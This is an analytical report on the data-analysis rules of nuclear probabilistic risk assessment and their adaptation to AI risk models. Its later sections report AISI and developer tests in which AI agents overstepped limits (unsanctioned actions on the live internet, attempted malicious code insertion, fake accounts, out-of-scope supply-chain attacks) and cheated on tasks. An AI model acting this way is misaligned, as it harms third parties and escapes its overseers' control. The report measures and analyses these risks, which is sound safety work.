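Reviewers can check a prior only if they know where it came from and why the analyst chose it. High-level requirement DA-E serves this purpose by requiring analysts to document the methods, inputs, assumptions and results of the data analysis. Under DA-E2, this documentation includes the rationale for each prior. The NRC wants documentation that lets others easily reproduce and justify the results. It also expects analysts to identify sources of model uncertainty, and gives the choice of data source as an example.

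A useful entry for the circulating water pumps would include more than a note that the analyst "used industry data." It would name the NRC report and its edition, give the prior's two parameters, explain why these pumps belong to the industry population, and identify which years of plant records supplied the 80 demands. It should also mention any reason for doubt, such as dirtier water than at most plants. A reviewer could then repeat the calculation and dispute the argument about the water.

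NEI and NRC staff disagreed about how to review documentation. NEI's draft did not require a separate review of each documentation requirement and let reviewers judge the documents by whether they had been able to follow the technical work. An NRC commenter objected that experienced reviewers fill in missing pieces with their own assumptions. Even if they guess correctly, the next analyst still has to work from a vague document. The objection is strong for priors, since an expert can often guess why a colleague chose an industry average and may not notice that the colleague never considered whether it applied.

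Under the draft, if reviewers can't assess an analysis because its documentation is inadequate, they write a finding against both the technical analysis and the documentation. The finding concerns only the documentation if it is incomplete but reviewers can still assess the analysis.

### How operators close findings

After a review, the operator corrects the PRA or explains why a finding does not matter. These explanations were often weak. In October 2014, an NRC working group reported that some did not fully describe the finding, only disagreed with the reviewers, or did not address the extent of the problem. For example, reviewers might find that an analyst skipped the update for one pump. If the operator updates only that pump, the finding appears resolved, but the analyst may have skipped 11 other components for the same reason.

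No explicit procedure for closing findings existed at the time, though the NRC had accepted new peer reviews for that purpose. NRC staff later set out their expectations for a closure review, including its scope, team qualifications and documentation. The industry wrote a procedure for an "independent assessment", in which people who did not do the work check whether the correction resolves the finding. NRC staff observed some of these assessments, and the NRC met NEI in July 2019 to give feedback on them.

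Operators don't have to close most findings. Gilbertson, Vasavada and Weerakkody (2020), in *Regulatory Guide 1.200, Revision 3*, a briefing for the NRC's advisory committee, agreed with industry that each operator should weigh the costs and benefits of closing them. If a finding stays open, then before each later use of the PRA the operator must assess what the finding means for that application, document the justification and make any necessary changes. An independent assessment saves the operator from repeating this work and reduces the work of NRC staff.

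### When a data change needs a new review

Some corrections change the PRA so much that they need a peer review of their own. The NRC calls these changes upgrades and limits the review to the parts that changed. An upgrade can involve:

- a method that the plant's peer-reviewed PRA has not used before
- a method already in use, but in a different context
- changes that bring in supporting requirements that reviewers had not reviewed or that did not previously apply

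Other changes are maintenance and need no new peer review. The table applies these definitions to some typical changes in data analysis.

| Change | Likely classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Add five years of failures and demands to existing updates | Maintenance | The method stays the same |
| Update generic estimates with plant data for the first time | Upgrade | Bayesian updating is new to this PRA |
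| Replace a single-factor common-cause model with the alpha factor model | Upgrade, if the PRA has not used it before | The model is new to this PRA |
| Take credit for repairs for the first time | Upgrade | DA-C15 and DA-D9 did not apply before |

None of the criteria refers to the size of the effect on risk. In the earlier example, an ordinary update for a relief valve with five failures raised the core damage frequency by 11%. If the plant already used Bayesian updating for such valves, the update would count as maintenance, and no outside reviewer would have to check whether the five failures belonged together. But a new common-cause model would need a review even if it barely changed the result.

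Once reviewers have approved a method and the plant's procedure for keeping data up to date, requiring a new review every time a pump fails would be expensive and would discourage updates. Without new reviews, though, the quality of later data depends on the plant following its own procedure, and peer reviewers can't know how well staff will classify failures years later.

### New methods

The NRC applies stricter rules to a newly developed method, such as a new statistical technique for combining data. NEI's draft defined this as a method that has not had a formal peer review and was developed either separately from established methods or by fundamentally changing one. Reviewers first assess the method itself. A plant that adopts it then needs another review of how it applied the method, because using the new method counts as an upgrade.

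In the first review, the team checks whether the method has a sound scientific basis, whether its input data are relevant, and whether its developers had defensible reasons for removing data. The team must also understand why the method's results differ from those of similar methods. It needs at least two reviewers, and none of them should have written the method or report directly to someone who did. Operators may not use the method in a PRA that supports a licensing application while any finding on it remains open, but they can still ask the NRC to assess the method directly.

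Rules for reviewing new PRA methods were the main reason for Revision 3 of the guide, NRC staff told the agency's advisory committee. The 2009 standard neither defined new methods nor contained requirements for reviewing them. According to Gilbertson and colleagues, this gap slowed the agency's work on fire-protection applications and made staff lose confidence in peer reviews of new methods. The NRC had added a licence condition for plants that wanted to use PRA results to set how long equipment could stay out of service, requiring its permission for any change to a PRA method outside the approved limits. To close the gap in the standard, the guide endorses 6 high-level and 21 supporting requirements from the Pressurized Water Reactor Owners Group.

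NEI's *Performance of PRA Peer Reviews Using the ASME/ANS Advanced Non-LWR PRA Standard* (2020) sets out a separate review procedure for advanced reactors that do not use ordinary water as coolant. Developers of these reactors are more likely to need new methods for judging data, such as Vaddi and Yigitoglu's similarity score.

### What reviewers can miss

A peer review tests whether a PRA meets the standard, but a PRA that meets it can still contain a wrong failure rate. Staff noted in comments published by the NRC that a method might do what the standard asks but do it inadequately. EPRI's miscalculated test for prior-data conflict shows how this could happen with data. An analyst who copied the spreadsheet formula would get about half the correct probability, and a reviewer who compared the result with EPRI's printed example would find a match.

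Reviewers from the same industry are likely to know the same handbooks and use the same software. If a program handles lognormal priors badly, a reviewer who repeats the update in that program will reproduce the error. Reviewers also have professional reasons to avoid harsh judgements. A consultant may want future work from the operator, and an engineer's own plant may be reviewed next. The NRC's comments on the 2018 draft contain no evidence that reviewers softened findings for these reasons, but the independence rules would not prevent it.

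The NRC commenters were more concerned about consistency. NEI's draft listed greater consistency between reviews as an expected benefit, and one commenter replied that if this was still a goal after almost 20 years, the industry was perhaps "doing something fundamentally wrong". Another pointed out that the procedure had no way to collect and report the inconsistencies that reviews revealed. These were informal remarks on a draft, and the NRC later endorsed the final version, but they show that some people who relied on peer reviews had doubts about how well the reviews worked.

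The best argument for using industry experts is that few other people could do the job. Someone who has never sorted maintenance records may not realise that a "minor leak" is a failure for one valve and irrelevant for another. Reviewers can also do more than check documents. In one of EPRI's examples, the team that objected to the missing updates calculated how much difference they would make, and rejected the analyst's explanation as misleading. NEI says the reviews also spread knowledge between plants, because reviewers take what they learn back to their own PRAs.

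The NRC can also audit the data itself, as it did with the portable-equipment data, which the owners' group regrouped afterward. But NRC staff usually rely on the peer review to decide where to look, so a wrong failure count that the reviewers missed is unlikely to lead to an audit.

The NRC's own risk models, called SPAR models, provide another check. They are separate from the operators' PRAs, and NRC staff use them to judge how serious an inspection finding is. In remarks printed in Nuclear Plant Journal (2019), a speaker opposed proposals to abandon them, arguing that they let the regulator make independent decisions and that not every operator's PRA would meet the agency's needs. A large difference between a plant's SPAR model and its operator's PRA could lead staff to a bad parameter at that plant, but comparing the two would not reveal an error in industry data that both used.

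None of this shows what proportion of data errors peer reviewers catch. The industry could measure this proportion by planting known errors in a data package, such as a misplaced decimal point, an unsuitable prior and a wrongly excluded failure, and giving the package to several review teams. The NRC's list of characteristics for an acceptable peer review does not include such a test.

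## Where AI risk models get their parameters

An AI risk model breaks a path from an AI system to harm into steps and gives each step a probability or quantity, much as a PRA does. The numbers come mainly from expert judgement, which is only a fallback under DA-D2. A peer reviewer who doubts a pump's failure probability can ask for the maintenance log, but most parameters in today's AI risk models have no comparable record to check.

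### How researchers quantify AI risk

Researchers have often built scenarios and estimated risks in separate lines of work, according to Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, tries to combine the two. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe its method in six steps:

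1. Choose a set of representative scenarios.
2. Break each one down into the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.
3. Estimate these for attackers who have no useful help from AI.
4. Choose indicators of AI capability, such as benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts how each estimate would change at each level of the indicator.
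6. Combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws random values for every parameter many thousands of times.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) calls for less precise estimates. Assessors trace pathways forward from an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and access to possible harms, and backward from those harms, then place each result in a band that spans orders of magnitude. As Murray and colleagues describe it, the suggested formula multiplies the probability that a capability exists, the probability that someone then misuses it, and the probability that the misuse causes harm. With invented values of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01, the result is 1 in 2,000, and the assessor would report only the band that contains it.

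In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) compare SaferAI's method with one that some of them proposed earlier. The earlier method uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that feed into it. The network includes defences as well as attackers' capabilities, and is meant to estimate whether a cyber threat has crossed a threshold for action. Both methods rely on experts for many of their numbers.

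### A ransomware model in detail

SaferAI's most fully documented model concerns ransomware attacks on firms with 75 to 250 employees. It is one of nine cyber models in Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. In the model, criminal groups of about ten people break in through a software vulnerability, copy the firm's data, encrypt its systems and demand a ransom.

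The model has 16 parameters. Two early steps, scouting for targets and preparing tools, have a success probability of 100%. The table gives the values of the other 14 for attackers without useful AI, and the benchmark that experts later used to estimate the effect of AI.

| Parameter | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 1 | 10 | 40 | BountyBench |
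| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 | BountyBench |
| Gaining entry | 25% | 60% | 90% | BountyBench |
| Running malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% | BountyBench |
| Gaining administrator rights | 25% | 70% | 90% | BountyBench |
| Mapping the network | 70% | 85% | 95% | None |
| Spreading to other machines | 50% | 65% | 80% | Cybench |
| Collecting data | 75% | 90% | 95% | None |
| Keeping remote control | 80% | 90% | 100% | None |
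| Copying data out | 70% | 85% | 90% | None |
| Encrypting systems | 60% | 80% | 90% | Cybench |
| Victim pays | 15% | 30% | 50% | Cybench |
| Ransom cost per successful attack | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 | Cybench |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million | Cybench |

Multiplying the most likely probabilities from entry to encryption gives a 6.4% chance that an attempt succeeds. Ten groups each making 200 attempts a year would succeed 128 times. At roughly $0.8 million per success, the expected damage is $102 million a year.

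These baseline values rest on security firms' surveys, news reports, law enforcement sources and many assumptions. To estimate the number of groups, Murray and colleagues began with 700 affiliates, criminals who use ransomware supplied by its developers. They assumed that about 200 of these are ten-person groups, that 40% of the groups attack firms of this size, that 40% of those both copy and encrypt data, and that 29% of those enter through a vulnerability. This leaves nine groups, which they rounded to ten. The 700 is itself a guess, based on the number of affiliates that one large ransomware operation had at its peak.

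The number of attempts is even harder to establish because attackers don't publish their failures. Murray and colleagues calculated it three ways, got 150, 350 and 400, and settled on 200. To get 350, they took three or four successful attacks per person per year, assumed that 10% of attempts succeed, and multiplied by ten people. But three of the four records behind the attack rate give attacks per affiliate, and elsewhere the model treats some affiliates as groups of ten people. If the rate is per group, the result is 35 attempts, not 350. This would be the same kind of error as a mismatched component boundary in a PRA.

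The assumed 10% also conflicts with the model's own success probability of 6.4%. Using 6.4% would raise the 350 to about 550 and the 400 to 625, both above the model's 95th percentile. A reviewer could find these problems only because SaferAI published its calculations, which few PRA teams do.

Murray and colleagues compared their result with an outside figure. If every ransomware criminal earned as much as the members of these ten groups, global ransom payments would be about $600 million a year. A published estimate for 2024 is $813 million. The agreement is encouraging but is weak evidence, since errors in the number of attempts and in the probability of success could cancel out.

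### From benchmark scores to probabilities

To estimate the effect of AI, SaferAI asked experts to estimate ten parameters, assuming that attackers had unrestricted access to an AI system and that a given benchmark task was the hardest it could solve. The tasks for five parameters came from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. The tasks for the other five came from BountyBench, which has 40 real vulnerabilities that an AI system must detect, exploit or patch. SaferAI chose five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark.

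Some of the pairings are weak. For example, the experts had to use Cybench to judge how often victims pay, because its cryptography tasks give some indication of how well the attackers encrypt data. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the size of a ransom may have little to do with either benchmark.

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. In each round, every expert made 50 estimates, one for each of ten parameters at five levels of difficulty, and gave reasons for them. Each estimate included a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. After the first round, the experts discussed their answers in an online workshop led by superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and then answered again. This follows the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate,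 Aggregate), in which experts use discussion to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, without having to agree.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of groups, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the tasks became harder. One expert gave a value that was a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for all five tasks. Experts with unusual answers did not reliably give wide ranges. The correlation between an expert's distance from the group average and the width of their range averaged 0.38, and was only 0.08 for one expert.

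An earlier SaferAI pilot, reported in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), shows how such disagreements arise. The researchers asked experts about a single parameter, the probability that a criminal group successfully develops and deploys malware, and gave them a baseline of 25% from forecasters in another study. Of 20 people invited, seven answered every question, and the researchers excluded two of these for misunderstanding the task.

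The experts worked in two groups. When the hardest task the AI could solve had taken the fastest human team seven minutes, the groups' final averages were 28% and 27%. When it had taken that team just over four hours, the averages were 58% and 33%. The first group thought such an AI would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The second thought experts could learn little from neat, isolated exercises about real malware, which involves many connected problems.

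The five answers for the four-hour task average 48%, but no expert gave a figure between 33% and 55%. Similarly, the relief valve's posterior mean fitted neither of the two explanations for its failures. The experts disagree about whether the exercises are relevant, so more exercises of the same kind would not settle their disagreement. Murray and colleagues recommend tests that more closely resemble the real step, such as uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a task with and without AI.

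### Simulated experts

SaferAI used human experts to estimate the effect of AI for only one of its nine cyber models, because expert panels take weeks or months. For the other eight, it prompted a large language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

SaferAI also ran the simulated panel on the ransomware model, where it could compare the results with a human panel's. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and their estimates of the total increase in risk were sometimes less than a tenth of the human panel's. They also agreed with one another more than the human experts did, which may only mean that five personas of one LLM are not very different. They sometimes predicted that an AI system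 that could solve harder tasks would help attackers less than a weaker one.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also supplied the Cybench score that SaferAI used for the state of the art in October 2025, so it was both a subject of the risk assessment and the source of its parameters. Jackson and colleagues warn of this circularity and add that a more capable LLM might recognise the evaluation and bias its answers. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) focuses on how to evaluate LLM panels before using them in risk models. It cites an earlier study in which LLM ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with human ratings.

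### Generic data, plant data and their AI counterparts

In the table, the first four rows list inputs to AI risk models that resemble the generic data in a PRA, and the last three list inputs that resemble plant-specific data.

| Input | Nearest nuclear counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Incident databases and threat reports | Industry failure records | They seldom include failed attacks or identify AI's role |
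| Expert panels | Expert judgement under DA-D2 | They supply most of the parameters, not just those for novel equipment |
| Benchmarks that compare many AI systems | Data on similar equipment | The tasks only resemble the step in the model |
| Human performance on the same tasks | Reference performance of standard equipment | It ranks tasks by difficulty but gives no failure rate |
| Evaluations of one AI system | Tests of the plant's own pumps | Laboratory conditions may differ greatly from real use |
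| Uplift studies with one AI system | Tests under realistic conditions | They are expensive and sometimes impossible |
| Usage logs and incidents for one AI system | The plant's maintenance log | Misuse may leave no recognisable trace |

The comparison is weakest for evaluations. When a plant tests a pump, it observes the event in the model, a demand on which the pump starts or fails. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 22 of Cybench's 40 tasks (55%), but an analyst can't enter that result in the updating formula as 22 successes in 40 attempts to spread through a company's network. SaferAI's models instead use the score to select which of the experts' distributions to apply. Repeating the benchmark can't correct an expert who misjudged what the score means.

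An expert's range also doesn't reflect differences between plants, as the width of an industry prior does. The ransomware model's range for gaining entry, 25% to 90%, nearly matches that of a beta distribution with α = 3 and β = 2, so the estimate has only as much weight as five attempts, compared with 395 demands for the circulating water pumps' prior. Ten well-documented attempts would count for twice as much as the estimate, but attackers rarely disclose their attempts, and victims can report only the attacks they detect.

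Ordinary updating also assumes that the parameter stays the same while data accumulate. Unlike pumps, attackers and defenders study their failures, and developers replace AI systems quickly. Murray and colleagues note that data more than a year old may no longer apply, though they often had to use older data. The no-AI baseline is also becoming harder to measure. Jackson and colleagues expect recent attacks carried out without AI to become increasingly difficult to find as criminals adopt it in ways that outsiders can't see.

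Parameters also depend on one another. An AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it, so several steps of an attack become easier together. A model with 16 parameters has 120 pairs that could be correlated. SaferAI accounts for some of this dependence by basing several steps on the same benchmark score and by drawing all values in a simulation run from one expert. Jackson and colleagues say that most current models assume the parameters are independent.

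The ransomware model leaves out the probability that an attacker gets past the AI system's safeguards, a parameter for which system-specific data would be especially useful. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full access, because criminals could still get around the safeguards of leading systems when the model was built. Two AI systems with the same benchmark scores therefore get the same risk estimate, even if one refuses nearly all harmful requests and the other has no safeguards. The model estimates the risk posed by a level of capability, so a developer would have to add the effect of its own system's safeguards.

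### What existing rules ask for

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls on its signatories to model and estimate systemic risks, the large-scale risks of the most advanced AI models. Signatories should use "state of the art" risk modelling methods, but, as Jackson and colleagues point out, the Code does not define these, and experts have not agreed on what they are. AI companies' commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit and California's SB 53 also leave most of the method open. DA-D1, by contrast, at least identifies the parameters that need plant evidence.

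According to Jackson and colleagues, SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could plausibly contribute to an event causing more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Developers of the most advanced AI must assess such risks and publish their assessments. These thresholds specify the size of the harm, but they don't provide a method for estimating the probability of exceeding it.

New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to report critical safety incidents. These reports could become the nearest equivalent of a plant's failure log, but to calculate a rate, an analyst also needs a denominator, such as the number of times people tried to misuse the AI system. Usage logs could supply part of this number, but only for AI systems that run on the developer's own servers.

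### Whether the numbers are premature

Supporters of quantification argue that a number can be proved wrong. If a model predicts that AI will increase damage from cyberattacks tenfold and recorded damage hardly changes, the modelers have to explain why. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is harder to refute. Murray and colleagues add that regulators can use numbers to set limits. In aviation, for example, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Numerical estimates also show where experts disagree, as they did for malware in the pilot, and which step of an attack is the bottleneck.

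Critics object mainly that nobody can check the results. Jackson and colleagues note that the catastrophes these models describe have not happened and that near misses are poorly documented. Core damage is also rare, but PRA analysts can count pump and valve failures across the industry. Breaking a rare event into steps makes its probability easier to estimate only if someone can observe the steps, and most steps in AI risk models are nearly as hard to observe as the final harm.

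More detail can therefore make an estimate look better than it is. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop doubted that such sparse data justified complex models. They also pointed out that a model covers only the scenarios its developers thought of, so its total may be a lower bound on the risk. Regulators who want assurance that a system is safe need an upper bound.

SaferAI advises against using its exact figures for decisions. For AI at its October 2025 level, the simulated experts' most likely estimate for the ransomware scenario was $103 million a year, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of $8.8 million to $1.75 billion. That range extends over four tenfold bands, so reporting bands instead of exact figures would not give a clear answer either. A regulator who set a limit of $500 million could not tell from this model whether the risk was above or below it.

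Murray and colleagues believe that the results are still useful for comparisons, such as which risks to address first. This is reasonable in principle, since the same defence can reduce damage most in two models that give different totals. But some of SaferAI's comparisons may be products of the method. In two of the nine scenarios, AI at the 2025 level appeared to reduce the risk, partly because the simulated experts thought unreliable AI tools might hinder the attackers, and partly because they gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline.

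SaferAI's formula for the mean of a quantity shows how this can happen. The mean is (a + 4m + b) / 6, where a and b are the lowest and highest possible values and m is the most likely one. Suppose the baseline number of attacks has a most likely value of 10 and a range from 1 to 100, so its mean is 23.5. If a simulated expert expects AI to increase attacks and raises the most likely value to 12, but gives a range of only 5 to 25, the mean falls by 45%, to 13.

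## Rules for AI parameters modelled on the standard

Like a PRA analyst, anyone who estimates a parameter for an AI risk model has to decide what to count, which data to use and how to combine them. The six rules in the table are a new draft that adapts the ASME/ANS clauses to those decisions. No standards body or regulator has issued them.

| Draft rule | Nuclear counterpart |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the event and the boundary of the AI system before counting | DA-A |
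| 2. Use system-specific data for the parameters that drive the result | DA-D1, Category II |
| 3. Allow generic values for the rest, with reasons | DA-C and DA-D1, Category II |
| 4. State and justify each prior | DA-E2 |
| 5. Test the prior against the data before updating | DA-D4 |
| 6. Restrict old data after a change to the model, its safeguards or its deployment | DA-D8 |

Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, show what the rules would involve. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers 122 runs in which AI agents had to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated computer network. AISI tested seven models, gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous activity. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations on the live internet,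 spread over 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

### One incident, ten runs or nineteen actions

To estimate a probability, an analyst needs a numerator and a denominator in the same unit. If the risk model contains the event "an agent takes at least one unsanctioned action on the live internet during a test run", the denominator is 122 runs and the numerator is the 10 runs in which this happened. Using the 19 actions as the numerator would count a run with two actions as two runs.

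The 19 actions also weren't independent, since according to AISI they came mainly from one sustained line of activity by one agent. They can still be used to estimate a different parameter, the number of unsanctioned actions per affected run, which averages 1.9. The AI Incident Database lists the whole episode as a single incident (*Incident 1633*). That would be the right count for estimating how often an AISI evaluation leads to an incident, but the analyst would then need the number of evaluations as the denominator.

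The definition must also specify the behaviour. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6% of runs in other AISI tests. In the July tests, it took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 1 of 35 runs (2.9%). Cheating is the broader event because it includes shortcuts and workarounds. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes 10 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5 in the July tests in which flawed instructions put the intended route to the solution off-limits. The model tried to attack that route anyway in 7 of them. These runs are separate from the 10 with unsanctioned internet actions, and an analyst who confused the two sets would get a rate of 70%.

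A wrong denominator can do as much damage. In an assessment of its own cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic used its model Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts with possible signs of internet access. The scan found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as severe. That is about 1 in 2.3 million transcripts, while Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 AISI runs. A transcript needed only something like a web address to be included, so few are likely to resemble AISI's runs. The analyst needs to know how many transcripts involved a hard hacking task and a live connection.

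An AI agent's system boundary has to include its tools, instructions, internet access and safeguards as well as the model. OpenAI notes in its account of third-party cyber evaluations that AISI meant to authorise attacks only on the simulated networks. But AISI did not explicitly tell the agents how they could and couldn't use the internet. The same model with clearer instructions could have a different rate, so it counts as a different system for this parameter.

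The boundary of an agent's run can be harder to set than a pump's physical boundary, because an agent can create accounts and find collaborators during the run. In AISI's tests, one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and later agents found and used them. The analyst can still put everything an agent creates inside the boundary of its run, and record as a shared cause anything that other agents reuse. It matters more that the analyst sets the boundary before counting, because a developer who sets it afterwards can leave out the worst runs.

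### Which parameters need data from the system itself

Category II of DA-D1 requires plant data only for the events that matter most to the risk. AI modellers have a similar reason to be selective, since realistic tests are expensive. AISI's optstop software is already selective within a single evaluation. It keeps running tests where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimates are precise or stable enough.

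The nuclear thresholds would not work, however. In many AI risk models, harm occurs only if every step in a chain succeeds. If any one step were impossible, the modelled risk would be zero, so each step has a Fussell-Vesely importance of 1, which is 200 times the nuclear threshold. Every step in SaferAI's ransomware model would therefore count as significant, and the threshold would give the analyst no way to choose between them.

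A more useful measure is how much the result changes over a parameter's plausible range. Eleven parameters in the ransomware table determine how many attacks succeed. Moving the number of criminal groups from its 5th to its 95th percentile multiplies the expected damage by 40. The factor is about 7 for the number of attempts, and about 4 for each of gaining entry, running malicious code and gaining administrator rights. It is less than 2 for the other six. With a threshold of 2, the analyst would have to find data for five parameters and could use generic values for six.

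These ranges come from the judgements that the data are supposed to check, so an overconfident expert who gives a narrow range could exempt a parameter that badly needs testing. The analyst can guard against this by setting each exempt probability to 1, as in risk achievement worth. The step of mapping the network has a most likely success probability of 85%, so setting it to 1 would raise the estimated damage by only 18%. This check limits how far the model can understate the risk through that step, but not how far it can overstate it.

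The rule is harder to apply to parameters that strongly affect the result but describe the outside world rather than an AI system. No developer can find out how many ransomware groups exist by testing its model. For such parameters the rule would have to require recent observations of the outside world. Often there are none, and the analyst should then record the requirement as not met. Most current AI risk models would fail on several parameters. The rule is still worth keeping, because if it accepted expert estimates as equivalent to data, users of the risk model could not tell which numbers had any evidence behind them.

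Analysts need to give written reasons for using a generic value, because AI has no equivalent of a large population of similar pumps. These reasons could follow the format of the relevancy test that Argonne and GE Hitachi developed for sodium-cooled reactors, which compares function, ways of failing and environment. For example, an analyst might consider AISI's cheating rates, which ranged from 7.8% to 14.1% for five models, as a generic source for unsanctioned internet actions. The agents solve hacking tasks in both cases, so their function is the same, but the failure is different and the environment may be too. The cheating rates are therefore partially relevant at best. Analysts can usually find a reason to use a convenient number, but other people can dispute the reason if it names specific similarities and differences.

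### Testing a prior against AISI's runs

Suppose a panel of experts had put the probability of an affected run at 1% before the July tests, with as much confidence as 200 runs would justify. This estimate corresponds to a beta prior with α = 2 and β = 198. Under the fourth draft rule, the analyst would record who the experts were, what evidence they had, and whether they were thinking of models with or without safeguards. AI parameters often have so little data that the estimate depends mostly on the prior, so justifying the prior matters more than in a PRA with a long plant record.

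Some experts will object that they can't defend a figure like 200 runs, and that the rule would make them invent a justification. The analyst can instead ask how many affected runs in 122 would surprise them. If 10 wouldn't surprise an expert, this prior doesn't match what that expert believes.

DA-D4 has analysts check the posterior. The draft rule puts the check before the update, because a posterior with a narrow interval looks trustworthy and people may start using it. With a beta prior, the probability of exactly k affected runs out of n is:

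P(k) = C(n, k) × B(α + k, β + n − k) / B(α, β)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n, and B is the beta function. The values from k = 10 to k = 122 add up to 0.00037. This is below EPRI's 0.05 level, so the data fail the test and the analyst should investigate before updating. Even five affected runs would have failed the test, because the probability of five or more is 0.031.

An analyst who updated anyway would get a posterior mean of 3.7% and a 90% interval from 2.2% to 5.6%. The interval excludes both the experts' 1% and the observed 8.2%. Results for the individual models show why:

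| Models | Affected runs / runs | Observed rate | Probability of a result at least this far from the prior mean | Mean after an ordinary update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 10 / 122 | 8.2% | 0.00037 | 3.7% |
| Mythos 5 | 9 / 43 | 20.9% | 0.0000007 | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 / 35 | 2.9% | 0.28 | 1.3% |
| Other five | 0 / 44 | 0% | 0.67 | 0.8% |

The conflict comes entirely from Mythos 5. If all seven models had the same probability of an affected run, the chance that nine or more of the ten affected runs would belong to Mythos 5 is about 3 in 10,000. In a comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol alone, the corresponding chance is 1.7%. The two developers' models faced similar conditions but were trained differently. Under DA-B, analysts should consider this kind of design difference before pooling, and here the analyst should not pool them.

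For Mythos 5, a Jeffreys prior gives a mean of 21.6% and a 90% interval from 12% to 32%. The expert prior can still be used for the other six models, which together had one affected run in 79. It is uncertain whether those six should be grouped, because one event is too few to show differences between them.

Even the interval for Mythos 5 is probably too narrow, because the calculation assumes independent runs and some agents reused what earlier agents had left on GitHub. AISI also found that some prompts wrongly led the agents to believe that no permitted solution existed. This shared cause can't explain every case, since some agents had the instructions they needed and still went out of scope. The analyst would have to read the transcripts to decide how many of the nine runs to count separately.

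With so many complications, the test may have detected a flaw in the experiment rather than in the prior, but either is a reason to wait. The test is slow to expose a pessimistic prior, as with the circulating water pumps. With this prior, AISI would need 690 runs without an unsanctioned action before the result fell below 0.05. An expert who already knows about the July incident can also choose a prior that passes the test. Developers could prevent this by recording and dating each prior before the evaluation starts.

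### From a permissive test to deployment

The 21.6% estimate applies to Mythos 5 under AISI's July conditions. It is not the probability that a released model will attack someone while working for a customer. AISI chose permissive conditions to measure what the models could do, and says the configurations it tested are not commercially available. It also says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other contexts.

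An estimate for deployment also needs at least two more parameters, which are how often users give an agent a task of this kind and how often the safeguards fail to stop an unsanctioned action. Suppose a classifier blocks 95% of unsanctioned actions. If it ends the run the first time it blocks something, the rate for the same task falls from 21.6% to about 1.1%. But if the agent can try again, and makes 20 attempts that each have an independent 5% chance of getting through, at least one succeeds in 64% of the affected runs, and the rate is 14%. Counting single blocked requests would not show which figure is closer to the true rate, so the developer has to test complete runs with the safeguards on.

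### After a model, a safeguard or a test changes

The case for restricting the use of old data, as DA-D8 does, is stronger in AI, where developers replace whole models within months. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) compares successive OpenAI models in fully simulated tests with classifiers off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the main result, that GPT-5.6 Sol completed an out-of-scope attack in 6.3% of runs and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, in 29.2%. An analyst who applied the old figure to the new model would have underestimated the rate by a factor of almost five.

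Other comparisons of the same two models gave quite different results. OpenAI published a scope test when it launched GPT-6 Astra, and Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports figures from a simulation of everyday use. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) covers a test of hacking ability on a simulated company network called Zero Energy.

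| Test | Event | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI simulation | Completes an out-of-scope attack | 6.3% of runs | 29.2% of runs |
| OpenAI scope test | Goes beyond the authorised target | 48% of cases | 0% of cases |
| Simulated everyday use | Serious misbehaviour flags | 73 | 34 in 54,218 tasks |
| Zero Energy | Takes over the target systems | No runs | Every completed run |

GPT-6 Astra therefore looks much worse than its predecessor on one test of staying within scope and much better on another. OpenAI designed its test after its own agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and the model may have improved mainly in similar situations. The analyst can't correct the old data with a general factor for newer models, because even the direction of the change depends on the event.

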